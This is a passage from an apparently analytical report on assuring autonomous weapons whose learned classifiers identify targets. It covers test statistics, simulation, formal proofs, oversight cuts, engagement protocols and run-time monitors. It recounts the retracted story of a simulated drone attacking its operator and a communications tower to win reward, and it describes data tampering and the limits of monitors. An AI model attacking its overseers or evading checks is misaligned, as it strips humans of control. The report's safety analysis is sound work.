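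This is worrying for a weapon, because an army is likely to photograph enemy tanks from every side and tractors much less thoroughly. The component might then classify a tractor seen from an unfamiliar angle as a tank and show no uncertainty. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard that uses the viewing angle, which is available to the system. Ordinary code compares that angle with the one in the nearest training image for each candidate vehicle, and passes the decision to a person if the gap is large. A weapon with no link to a person should hold fire instead.

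The same problem arises between regions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it to do well in the European trials, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, calls for test data from conditions as close as possible to those of use, and for a new hazard analysis before a system moves to a new setting.

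The last cause is underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, uses the term for models that reach similar accuracy in validation but can behave very differently on other data. Several solutions fit the training data, and which one training produces depends on chance.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained the same speech recognition system six times on the same 460 hours of speech, from the same starting point. They changed only the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the training examples. On held-back recordings similar to the training data, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different public collection of voices, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The version that did best on the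 first set did worst on the second. A model with four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points over three runs.

The result is for speech, and the size of the effect will differ for images of tanks. But it undermines the natural approach of training several classifiers and keeping the one that tests best. Engineers should compare the versions on images from places absent from their training data, and treat disagreement as a sign that the data don't determine the answer. Approval should also apply to a single trained version rather than to the training procedure, because repeating the procedure can produce a component that behaves differently.

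### The tank classifier that learned the weather

People often illustrate misleading cues with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It sorts every photograph correctly, including those they held back, but fails on a new batch. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

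The story of a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned an irrelevant clue in the photographs is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects printed versions dating back to 1992, found no primary source. The versions differ on nearly everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the clue was cloud, shadow or the way the film was developed. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s where Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. This was a guess, and nobody seems to have confirmed it. Laveen Kanal, who worked on a real Army project of that period to find tanks in aerial photographs, recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports.

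The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make this mistake, because engineers now standardise brightness, randomly alter training images and usually start from a network already trained on a wide variety of photographs. That is fair for brightness. But Shaya's network could still identify most of the vehicles from the ground around them, even though it too had started from photographs and Shaya had adjusted the contrast and shifted the images. So although the story is worthless as evidence, the problem it warns about is real and has appeared in images of actual military vehicles. Those images are research benchmarks, however, and do not show that any fielded weapon has failed in this way.

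### The drone that attacked its operator

The other story, from 2023, is about a system that learns by trial and error. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final order. In his account, as reported by PolitiFact, the drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. After further training not to do that, it attacked the communication tower instead.

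Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation.

The story isn't evidence that any drone has behaved this way or is likely to, but it illustrates a badly written objective quite well. For the drone to behave this way, the designers would have to reward it for destroying missile sites whether or not the operator approved, and include the operator and the tower in the simulation as things it could attack. They would then have corrected the fault by penalising one bad action at a time, which works only if they think of every bad action. A classifier with fixed weights couldn't do any of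 this, because it labels images and doesn't plan.

Some weapons may contain parts that learn by trial and error, perhaps to steer. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such parts. They have no labelled set of right answers, since a left turn may be safe or disastrous depending on what comes next. The requirements therefore apply to whole sequences of actions and look much like those on the whole vehicle. In the paper's example, a delivery vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, and must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

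Such wording is easy to get wrong. Their third requirement, for example, is that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle on any mission "with probability of 0.1". They presumably mean that there must be at most a one-in-ten chance of a collision, but someone could read it as requiring only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a collision.

Engineers can put the safety rules into training as a separate cost. The system then looks for the policy π, meaning its rule for choosing actions, that solves

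$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where *r* is the reward at each step, γ discounts later rewards, *c* is the cost of breaking a safety rule and *d* is the limit on total cost. This is better than a single score, because a large reward can't buy a breach of the limit. But the limit applies to an average. If *c* counts steps in an unsafe zone and *d* is 20, a vehicle that spends 40 steps there on half its missions and none on the rest satisfies the formula and breaks the written requirement half the time. For a weapon, an average of this kind could hide a rare mission with many deaths.

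The data requirements also change, because training usually takes place in a simulator, which becomes the source of the data. Imrie and colleagues apply the York headings to the simulator, which has to reproduce real motion accurately and cover the conditions of use. They also advise assuming that the reward reveals very little about the system's overall behaviour, so a high score in training is not evidence of safety. For a weapon, it is sensible to keep the power to fire and the response to a stop order out of the part that learns by trial and error.

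### General-purpose models as components

The classifier discussed so far chooses from a short list of possible answers. A general-purpose model takes in text or images of almost any kind and replies in words, so its answers are not limited to such a list. Militaries are already trying these models for command and planning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and the Chinese military's ChatBIT, both of which had reached the demonstration stage by 2024. If these models only give advice, they are not autonomous weapons, but a similar model could serve as the part of a weapon that interprets the scene.

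A large model trained on much of the world's imagery could make the weapon safer, because its training data probably includes objects that the designers forgot, such as combine harvesters, and it may well recognise them.

A limit such as "no more than one in 1,000" makes sense when engineers can define what they are counting, and they can't do that for every question someone might ask the model and every reply it might give. They also can't easily apply the York data requirements, because the supplier chose the training data for other purposes and may not disclose them. CNAS says testers should also examine other features, including later training on human feedback, fine-tuning for a particular job, and retrieval, in which the model looks up documents before it answers. With retrieval, someone can change the component's behaviour by editing a document, without changing the model.

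Broad training does not remove misleading cues by itself, either. Shaya repeated the radar experiments with SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. It matched the ordinary network's 99.1% on MSTAR, but it scored 79.2% with the vehicles blanked out, against 73.3% for the ordinary network, which suggests that it had learned more about the background. It scored only 16.8% in the unfamiliar places. This was one fairly small model with one training method, and the best general-purpose models of 2026 might do much better, but a buyer would need to see their results on the same test.

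A specification could deal with much of this by narrowing the model's task to a fixed question with three allowed answers: "listed tank", "other" and "unsure". Any other output would count as "unsure", and the weapon would hold fire. The specification could also freeze the model's version, its instructions and any documents it uses. Testers could then treat the model as a classifier and apply the sample requirements to it. But this would give up most of the model's intended uses, such as recognizing that a crew seems to be surrendering. It might be better to let the model describe the scene freely but use its answer only to stop an attack, never to permit one. Its mistakes would then result in missed targets, as long as nobody relaxed the requirements on the classifier because the model was there.

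### Deliberate deception

All these error rates are for undisguised vehicles. An opponent might want the weapon to miss real tanks, or to hit civilians and disgrace the army that sent it. The opponent can try to make a learned component fail by changing what it sees or by interfering with it earlier. Kroll and Berzins include tampering with training data, the model and its supply chain among the hazards that a safety analysis should cover.

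The specification can require records of where the data and the model came from, and checks that nobody has altered them since approval. CNAS also calls for independent teams that attack the data and the model during testing. Engineers should report those results separately from the ordinary error rate, because a few staged deceptions among thousands of normal images would leave the average almost unchanged. They should also date the results, since opponents change their methods.

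## What testing can and cannot show

A requirement such as "no more than one false alarm per 1,000 vehicles" is useful only if testers can check whether the classifier meets it. They could point the naval gun at every forbidden angle, but they can't show a classifier every vehicle it might encounter, so they test it on a sample and estimate its false alarm rate from the results. That estimate holds only for vehicles like those in the sample and for the version of the classifier they tested.

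### From single parts to military exercises

The US Defense Department issued two guidebooks in 2025 for developmental testers, who test a weapon while engineers are still building it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February and covers AI in general. In its September guidebook, on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends starting with single parts, because a complete weapon can interact with the world in too many ways for anyone to test them all. Applied to the weapon that hunts tanks in a marked zone, the sequence would go roughly like this:

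1. *Component tests.* Testers run the classifier and its camera on large batches of images to find where recognition starts to fail.
2. *Simulation.* The weapon's software operates in an artificial world, much faster than real time. Testers then run it at normal speed on the computer it will carry, to see whether its decisions come soon enough.
3. *Mixed trials.* The real vehicle moves around a range while a computer feeds it simulated targets and threats.
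4. *Live developmental trials.* Everything is real, but the range is closed and the testers decide what the weapon meets.
5. *Operational tests.* Soldiers use the weapon in a realistic exercise.

Each step of testing covers fewer cases than the one before but represents them more accurately. A simulator can run a vast number of cases because its builders simplified the world, while a live exercise is realistic but too expensive to repeat often. The department therefore advises testers to use simulations to choose which live trials to run. Live trials should go to cases where the classifier's performance is in doubt, since those it obviously passes or fails aren't worth a trial. If a live result contradicts the simulation, the simulation is usually flawed, and testers have to repair it and repeat the earlier runs.

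Testers also have to test the parts together. Even if the tank classifier and the civilian detector each pass alone, the weapon might turn to get a better view of a tank and lose sight of the road beside it, where the detector could then miss civilians.

In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense wrote that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. The September guidebook puts the likely number of combinations of conditions in the billions to trillions. How the weapon behaves in the untested combinations is unknown.

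Good data are scarce too, especially on a foreign army's equipment. A test team may have two examples of the tank the weapon most needs to recognise, or none. Soldiers also change how they use a weapon. American crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. If crews did the same with an autonomous weapon, they would be using it in conditions in which nobody had tested it.

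### The rule of three

Suppose the specification allows the weapon to attack no more than one in 10,000 of the non-target vehicles it encounters, and each trial stages one such encounter. If the true chance of a wrongful engagement in each encounter is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* trials without a wrongful engagement is $(1-p)^n$.

After *n* clean trials, testers can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record unlikely. By convention "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest value they can't reject satisfies

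$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when *p* is small. This is the rule of three: *n* independent trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The confidence describes the test procedure, meaning that a weapon whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular weapon meets the limit.

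For a rate of one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure (29,956 without the approximations). The last column below assumes that a range can stage 20 approaches a day, 250 days a year.

| Limit on wrongful engagements per opportunity | Clean trials needed | Time on the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 years |
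| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 600 years |

A weapon that only just meets the requirement will probably fail this test. One that is twice as good as required, with a true rate of one mistake in 20,000 trials, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. To have a 95% chance, a weapon would need to be nearly 60 times better than required. Planners can allow for one mistake, but then they need about 47,000 trials.

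Independent trials are hard to obtain, even when testers record many approaches. If testers film 30 lorries, each a different model, from 1,000 positions each, they have 30,000 approaches. But if the classifier's mistakes depend mainly on the model of lorry, the test is closer to 30 independent trials. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is then about 10%.

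The trials must also reflect the conditions of use. Suppose one test vehicle in 100 was an ambulance, and the weapon made no mistakes in 30,000 trials. Those trials included only about 300 ambulances, enough to show that the weapon attacks fewer than one ambulance in 100. If one vehicle in ten in the real zone is an ambulance, the weapon could still wrongly attack ambulances once per 1,000 opportunities, ten times the limit, and the test would not have revealed it. Even a valid bound covers only the rate of wrongful engagements per opportunity, so the share of strikes that are wrongful still depends on the mix of vehicles in the zone.

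### Butler and Finelli on ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with far smaller failure rates. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that life-critical flight software was reliable enough. In their example, the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission had to be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

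One way around the problem is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the engineers would have needed to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

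One way to make software more reliable is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the system takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two of the three versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But engineers cannot assume that the failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent failures would have. Showing that the versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails. The same objection applies to a weapon that fires only when two classifiers agree, particularly if engineers trained both on the same photographs.

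Despite this argument, testing might still show that a weapon meets the one-in-10,000 requirement. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. If the weapon meets ten non-target vehicles an hour, the requirement allows one wrongful engagement per 1,000 hours, which is at the edge of what they call low reliability. They also make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If software receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure in 16 days.

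A computer can run stored images through a classifier very fast, so a classifier seems to fit that exception, but somebody has to obtain the images and know the right answer to each one. As Butler and Finelli point out, checking answers can take longer than running the program, and for the weapon it surely would.

The number of weapons also matters. If a thousand weapons each encountered ten non-target vehicles an hour and wrongly attacked one in 10,000, the most the limit allows, they would together make an average of one wrongful attack every hour. A government that found this intolerable might lower the limit to one in ten million, and the test would then need 30 million trials without a wrongful attack.

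Later specialists have not found a way around the basic result. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding safety class, but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

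### Getting by with fewer trials

Thirty thousand live trials is a lot, so testers look for other evidence to count towards the total. The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine what people already believed about a system with the new results. In a simple version, earlier evidence is worth *m* clean trials. After *n* more clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is above a limit $p_0$ is

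$$P(p > p_0) = (1-p_0)^{m+n}$$

With *m* at 20,000, the testers need only 10,000 trials of their own. But *m* is hard to justify. The earlier evidence might be a previous version's record in another country, or good results from a similar weapon, and no experiment can establish how many desert trials a year's record in the Baltic should count for. Two honest experts could put *m* at 20,000 and at 50, and the first would approve the weapon years before the second.

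Testers can also search for failures deliberately. The September guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which a team or a program repeatedly probes for weaknesses, and automated searches for the boundary where good performance turns bad. These methods find faults far better than random trials. A tester who suspects that the classifier confuses military ambulances with tanks can check this in an afternoon with a dozen ambulances, whereas a random sample might contain hardly any.

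A search for failures doesn't give a failure rate, because the testers chose the cases for being difficult. They can convert the results into a rate only if they know how common such cases are and how often the system fails in all the others. Suppose vehicles half hidden by trees make up 1% of encounters, and the classifier never fails on anything else. Then 300 trials with half-hidden vehicles, all without a failure, bound the overall failure rate at 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Ordinary trials would need 30,000 runs without a failure to give the same bound. Nearly all of that reduction in trials comes from assuming that the classifier never fails on anything else, which the 300 trials did not test.

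A targeted search for failures gives much stronger grounds for rejecting a weapon than for approving one. One repeatable attack on an ambulance is enough reason to return the classifier to its engineers, however many trials it passed before.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

Simulation could provide 30,000 trials, or 30 million. According to the Department of Defense, its policy requires people to check a simulation throughout its life and accredit it for a specific intended use. A simulator that predicts a drone's fuel consumption well may render lorries poorly, so its accreditation for fuel planning shouldn't carry over to target recognition.

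The main check on a simulation is to compare its results with live ones. The department wants analysts to compare the spread of the results as well as the average, and to look for where the simulation departs from reality. For the classifier, testers could film 300 real approaches, recreate each one in the simulator with the same vehicle, light and angle, and compare the two sets of scores. It would be better still to record the simulator's predictions before the live trials, so that nobody can tune it afterwards to match.

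Images are demanding to simulate because a classifier may react to details that a person would never notice, such as how the simulator draws the edge of a shadow. The classifiers that Rainey's group trained on simulated radar images did less well on real ones. A simulator can also leave out details that appear in real images. A classifier could do well in a simulator whose lorries are all clean and then fail on muddy ones.

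Suppose the weapon completes a million simulated encounters and 300 live ones without a mistake. The simulated runs bound the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce at about three in a million. Only the live trials cover failures caused by something missing from the simulator, such as mud, and 300 clean trials bound the rate of those at 1%, a hundred times the acceptable rate. To claim a lower rate, the engineers have to argue that the simulator omits nothing important. Simulated runs can't reveal what it omits, because the engineers built it from what they already knew.

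Testers can still use simulation to reject a bad design before anyone builds it and to choose which live trials to run. They can also simulate situations that would be wrong to stage with real people, such as a crowd running across the line of fire.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, rather than sampling, to show that a property holds for every input in some range. The Department of Defense recommends such methods in its February guidebook to complement physical tests.

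For an image classifier *f*, the property that researchers most often try to prove is that no small change to a given image *x* alters the answer:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel *i*, and ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. A tool can prove this by working out, layer by layer, the range of values each number inside the network could take. If a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool carries these ranges through to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "other" is above the highest possible score for "tank", the network will not label this lorry a tank in any image within the allowed changes.

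Often the ranges overlap and the result is inconclusive. The tool then has to split the problem into cases, typically by whether a particular unit is on or off. Each unit whose state is still unknown can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Scale remains the main limit on proving properties of neural networks in 2026. Researchers have proved properties over wide ranges of input for small networks, such as a set for aircraft collision avoidance in which each network has five inputs and 300 units. For image classifiers with millions of parameters, the published proofs mostly cover barely visible changes to a single image. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the February guidebook.

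Larger proofs would be of limited help. If the lorry turns by 20 degrees or drives through mud, thousands of pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof no longer applies. A proof also doesn't cover a kind of vehicle that wasn't in the set of images. If the classifier already misclassifies the lorry as a tank, the tool can prove that the classifier will keep doing so under every small change. Engineers ultimately want to prove that the weapon never attacks an ambulance, but they can't define that property in terms of pixels.

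Proof is much more useful for the ordinary code around the classifier. Engineers could prove that the computer never sends a command to fire when the position reading is outside the zone, the time has expired or the counter has reached its limit, whatever the classifier outputs. Such a proof covers every case, including ones nobody thought to test, but it assumes the position reading is correct. *Design for Validation*, by NASA researchers Johnson and Butler, warned that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to allow for it. For the weapon, that means keeping this code short and separate from the learned components from the start.

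### Why each update reopens the question

The 30,000 clean trials apply only to the version of the classifier that was tested, because retraining can introduce mistakes that the old version didn't make. A proof about the old network doesn't apply to the retrained one either.

Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after such changes, with automated tools where feasible, and a change to how the weapon moves between operating states may mean repeating the operational test of the whole system. The directive also requires testers to confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is militarily useful because an opponent who learns what the classifier misses will exploit it until someone retrains the classifier. But each update replaces a tested classifier with one that has no test record of its own. At one update a month, full retesting would take 360,000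 trials a year.

The practical way to retest an updated weapon is to run each new version overnight on images recorded in earlier trials. This catches many faults introduced by updates, and any specification should require it. It is weaker evidence than a fresh trial for two reasons. The recordings show only what the camera saw on the old version's flight path, and a new version might fly a different one. The developers have also seen the test images, so after a few rounds a clean score mostly shows that they have fitted the system to those images.

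Passing even fresh trials is weaker evidence if the team can keep submitting new versions. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team submits 20 such versions, each tested in new trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A specification should therefore require a record of every submitted version, including those that failed.

Testing can show even less about a weapon that keeps learning during its mission. The Department of Defense warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly everything the system learned in its original training. A weapon that spends months among ordinary lorries might lose its ability to recognise a rare ambulance, and no test before launch would have revealed the loss.

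### Who does the testing

In the United States the armed services run the operational tests of their own weapons, overseen by a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing, including that of the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, and it reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, explains that operational testing is meant to establish whether a weapon is useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specification. Independent oversight matters because a service that badly wants a weapon has a motive to choose easy test conditions, and the rule of three's bound on the failure rate may not hold in war if the trials were easier. For autonomous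 weapons, Directive 3000.09 also gives the office a role in deciding how much retesting follows a software change.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and expected to save $300 million a year. Civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives a lower starting figure of 94 employees, with 30 civilians and 15 service members left after the cut. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support.

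The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that authorised civilian posts at the testing office had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some. Even if all 45 people assessed weapons full time, which they don't, each would have almost four programmes. The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

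GAO identified a risk that weapons could reach troops with undetected faults, but it reported no confirmed case, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Former officials disagreed about what to expect. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, others accepted that weapons might reach troops faster but worried about independent oversight.

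The administration then proposed a further cut. In its *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), the Department of War (formerly Defense) requests $112.4 million for operational testing in 2027, down two-thirds from the $336.1 million enacted for 2026. The account had fallen only slightly from $348.7 million in 2025, so it doesn't show the cut of almost 80% to the office's budget that critics often attribute to the 2025 order.

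Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied to Hegseth in August 2026, complaining that the department had never supplied the analysis behind the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also cited a provision of the 2026 defence act that requires the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. They were worried about fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on the testing office's list in February 2026. A new autonomous weapon could easily be bought through one of these programmes.

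They also objected that the office had taken its annual reports off its public website. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern has some merit for learned components, because a published list of the objects that a classifier confuses with tanks would help anyone trying to fool it. But the law already lets the office classify such details, as long as it also gives Congress an unclassified version. That version could state how many clean trials a weapon had completed, in what conditions and with which software version, without naming the objects it misidentifies.

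## The engagement protocol and run-time safeguards

A weapon that has completed 30,000 trials without an error can still encounter a lorry unlike any in the tests. The engagement protocol is an ordered set of steps and checks that limits what the weapon can do when that happens. Ordinary code can enforce most of the protocol, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than the classifier.

### States, modes and checkpoints

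Much of the published guidance on engagement protocols and run-time safeguards comes from the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) and its predecessor, the *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). Both consist mainly of "precepts", short safety objectives that leave the design to the engineers.

A state is a condition the system can be in, such as "weapons armed". A mode is the kind of operation under way, such as transit, training or maintenance. Whether a state is safe depends on the mode. An armed weapon isn't safe in a warehouse, but both guides count it as safe, "except to the enemy", while it engages a target.

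For the weapon that hunts tanks in a marked zone, a simple protocol might have these states:

| State | What the weapon may do | What must happen before it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing; its weapon has no power | Default at start-up |
| Travelling | Move, but not fire | A commander activates it, its self-tests pass, and its stored limits match the approved ones |
| Searching | Look for listed tanks, but not fire | Position and clock readings are within the limits |
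| Attacking | Carry out one engagement | The classifier reports a listed tank, the civilian detector reports nobody nearby, and every fixed check passes |
| Holding | Move and observe, but not fire | Any check fails, or the operator orders it |
| Ended | Leave, land or disable itself | Time runs out, the count reaches its limit, or the operator ends the mission |

The protocol should forbid every transition that it doesn't list. For example, a weapon that has been holding must go back to searching and pass all the checks again before it attacks. A learned component may put the weapon into the holding state, but the component's report alone should never start an attack. Changes of mode also need safeguards. In one of the 2007 examples, a system switching from training to real operation has to clear its memory because false targets could otherwise remain in the weapon control system.

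The Department of Defense coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" in 2021 for a fixed check in which an operator or software reviews the system's planned action and either allows it or intervenes. "Deterministic" means that the same input always produces the same output, which is also true of a classifier with fixed parameters. The advantage of a software checkpoint over a classifier is that engineers can specify what it should do for every reading of position, time and count, then test or prove that it does.

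The guide allows the launch to count as a checkpoint, and therefore as authorisation to fire. That may be reasonable for a missile aimed at a single ship. But under this rule, a weapon that searches for two hours could make ten attacks with no fixed check after launch, so its specification should require a check before each engagement.

The 2021 guide is also unclear about how far a learned component may control firing. According to one passage, the functions for engaging and firing "should not be AI controlled". Read strictly, this rules out the running example, in which a classifier's score leads to a shot. But another passage accepts autonomous attacks on targets that an authorised person has defined beforehand, subject to senior review where Pentagon policy requires it. The two passages are compatible if the classifier can only propose an attack and ordinary code controls firing. That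 arrangement is sensible, but if the classifier labels a lorry as a tank and the other checks pass, the ordinary code will still fire at the lorry.

### What changed between 2007 and 2021

None of the 30 precepts in the 2007 guide deals with machine learning, although the guide's glossary defines artificial intelligence. Its most closely related concern is people loading new software onto a system in the field.

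One of its precepts, that safety-critical software should include only "required and intended functionality", would be very hard for a learned component to meet. The Department of Defense illustrated the precept with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with reused code, which gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Engineers can search ordinary code for unwanted functions and delete them, but when a classifier has learned to recognise vehicles partly from the ground around them, there is no separate piece of code to delete.

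The 2021 guide has 36 precepts and drops the one that required engineers to show that every function is intended. It adds a precept on partitioning, which means keeping safety software physically and functionally separate from the rest, for instance on its own processor. This is a weaker but more realistic requirement, because engineers have to contain functions that might be unintended instead of proving that there are none.

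The Department of Defense also added two precepts on learning. The operator should be able to switch learning off, and newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The weapon may still develop new decision rules during a mission if it only stores them for engineers to examine later. Learning in service cancels the earlier validation. It also means that the weapons in a fleet are no longer identical once one of them has learned something the others haven't.

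Elsewhere, the same guide allows learning to stay on during a mission if the likely benefit justifies the risk of "using non-validated decision logic". This exception is hard to reconcile with the precept unless it applies only to functions that don't affect safety, such as saving fuel. A specification for a weapon should follow the precept and forbid any use of new rules for recognising targets.

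These additions mostly concern learning after the weapon enters service and do less to address a classifier that was wrong from the start. For such a classifier, the guide recommends assessing the training data and rejecting any prediction outside the model's confidence limits. These measures would still miss an unfamiliar object, such as the combine harvester, if the classifier labels it with high confidence.

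### The run-time monitor

In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend supervising learned components with a simple run-time monitor because learned components are so difficult to assure, especially those that interpret images. If the monitor can reliably prevent harm, engineers don't have to trust the learned components as much.

Engineers first define a region of operation that is both safe and useful. While the system runs, a monitor compares its readings with that region. If the system is about to leave the region, a recovery function written in ordinary code takes over. It might make a small correction, reduce speed, halt temporarily or end the mission. The boundary needs enough margin for the recovery to work in time.

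Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor into guards. An environment guard might be a light sensor that detects when it is too dark for a drone's camera. A behaviour guard checks that outputs such as speed stay within the permitted range. A health guard checks for signs that the learned component is working poorly. The guards in their main example don't use machine learning, because people need more confidence in a guard than in the component it checks.

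Run-time monitoring works well for the limits on area, time and number. If the weapon follows a tank too close to the edge of its zone, the monitor blocks the shot, however high the classifier's score. The main weakness is shared equipment. If the monitor and the navigation software get their position from the same receiver, one fault can make both positions wrong.

Suppose the classifier labels a lorry as a "tank" with a score of 0.97. The weapon is well inside the zone, with an hour left and two engagements unused. Every reading is within bounds, so the monitor allows the attack. This kind of monitor can't detect a misidentified vehicle, because "tank" is a normal output.

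A health guard might help a little. One method makes small changes to the parts of the image that most affect the classifier's output and measures how often the output stays the same. An unstable output is a reason to hold fire. But the classifier may consistently misidentify a lorry that closely resembles a tank, even when the image is changed.

To catch the mistake, the monitor needs information that doesn't come from the classifier. Bloomfield and colleagues' example of a plausible claim is that a GPS guard cuts false detections of traffic lights by 80%. Such a guard is possible because traffic lights stay in one place and can be mapped. The monitor can similarly use a map to stop the weapon from firing near a hospital, but a map can't show which moving vehicles are lorries.

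A second sensor of a different kind is the obvious alternative. Suppose it confirms 90% of the tanks that the classifier finds and 10% of the vehicles that the classifier mistakes for tanks. On the open road described earlier, wrong engagements would fall from ten to one, and correct ones from 9.5 to about 8.6. About one strike in ten would still be wrong. If both sensors tend to mistake the same lorries for tanks, the improvement could mostly disappear. Interpreting the second sensor's data may also require another learned component, and then the monitor would no longer be simple.

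A monitor that can steer or land the weapon, as well as withhold fire, can create hazards of its own. For example, a false alarm might put live explosives on a public road. Every attack also reaches a point after which nobody can cancel it, such as when a shell is fired. The protocol has to identify that point and complete every check before it.

### Losing contact with the operator

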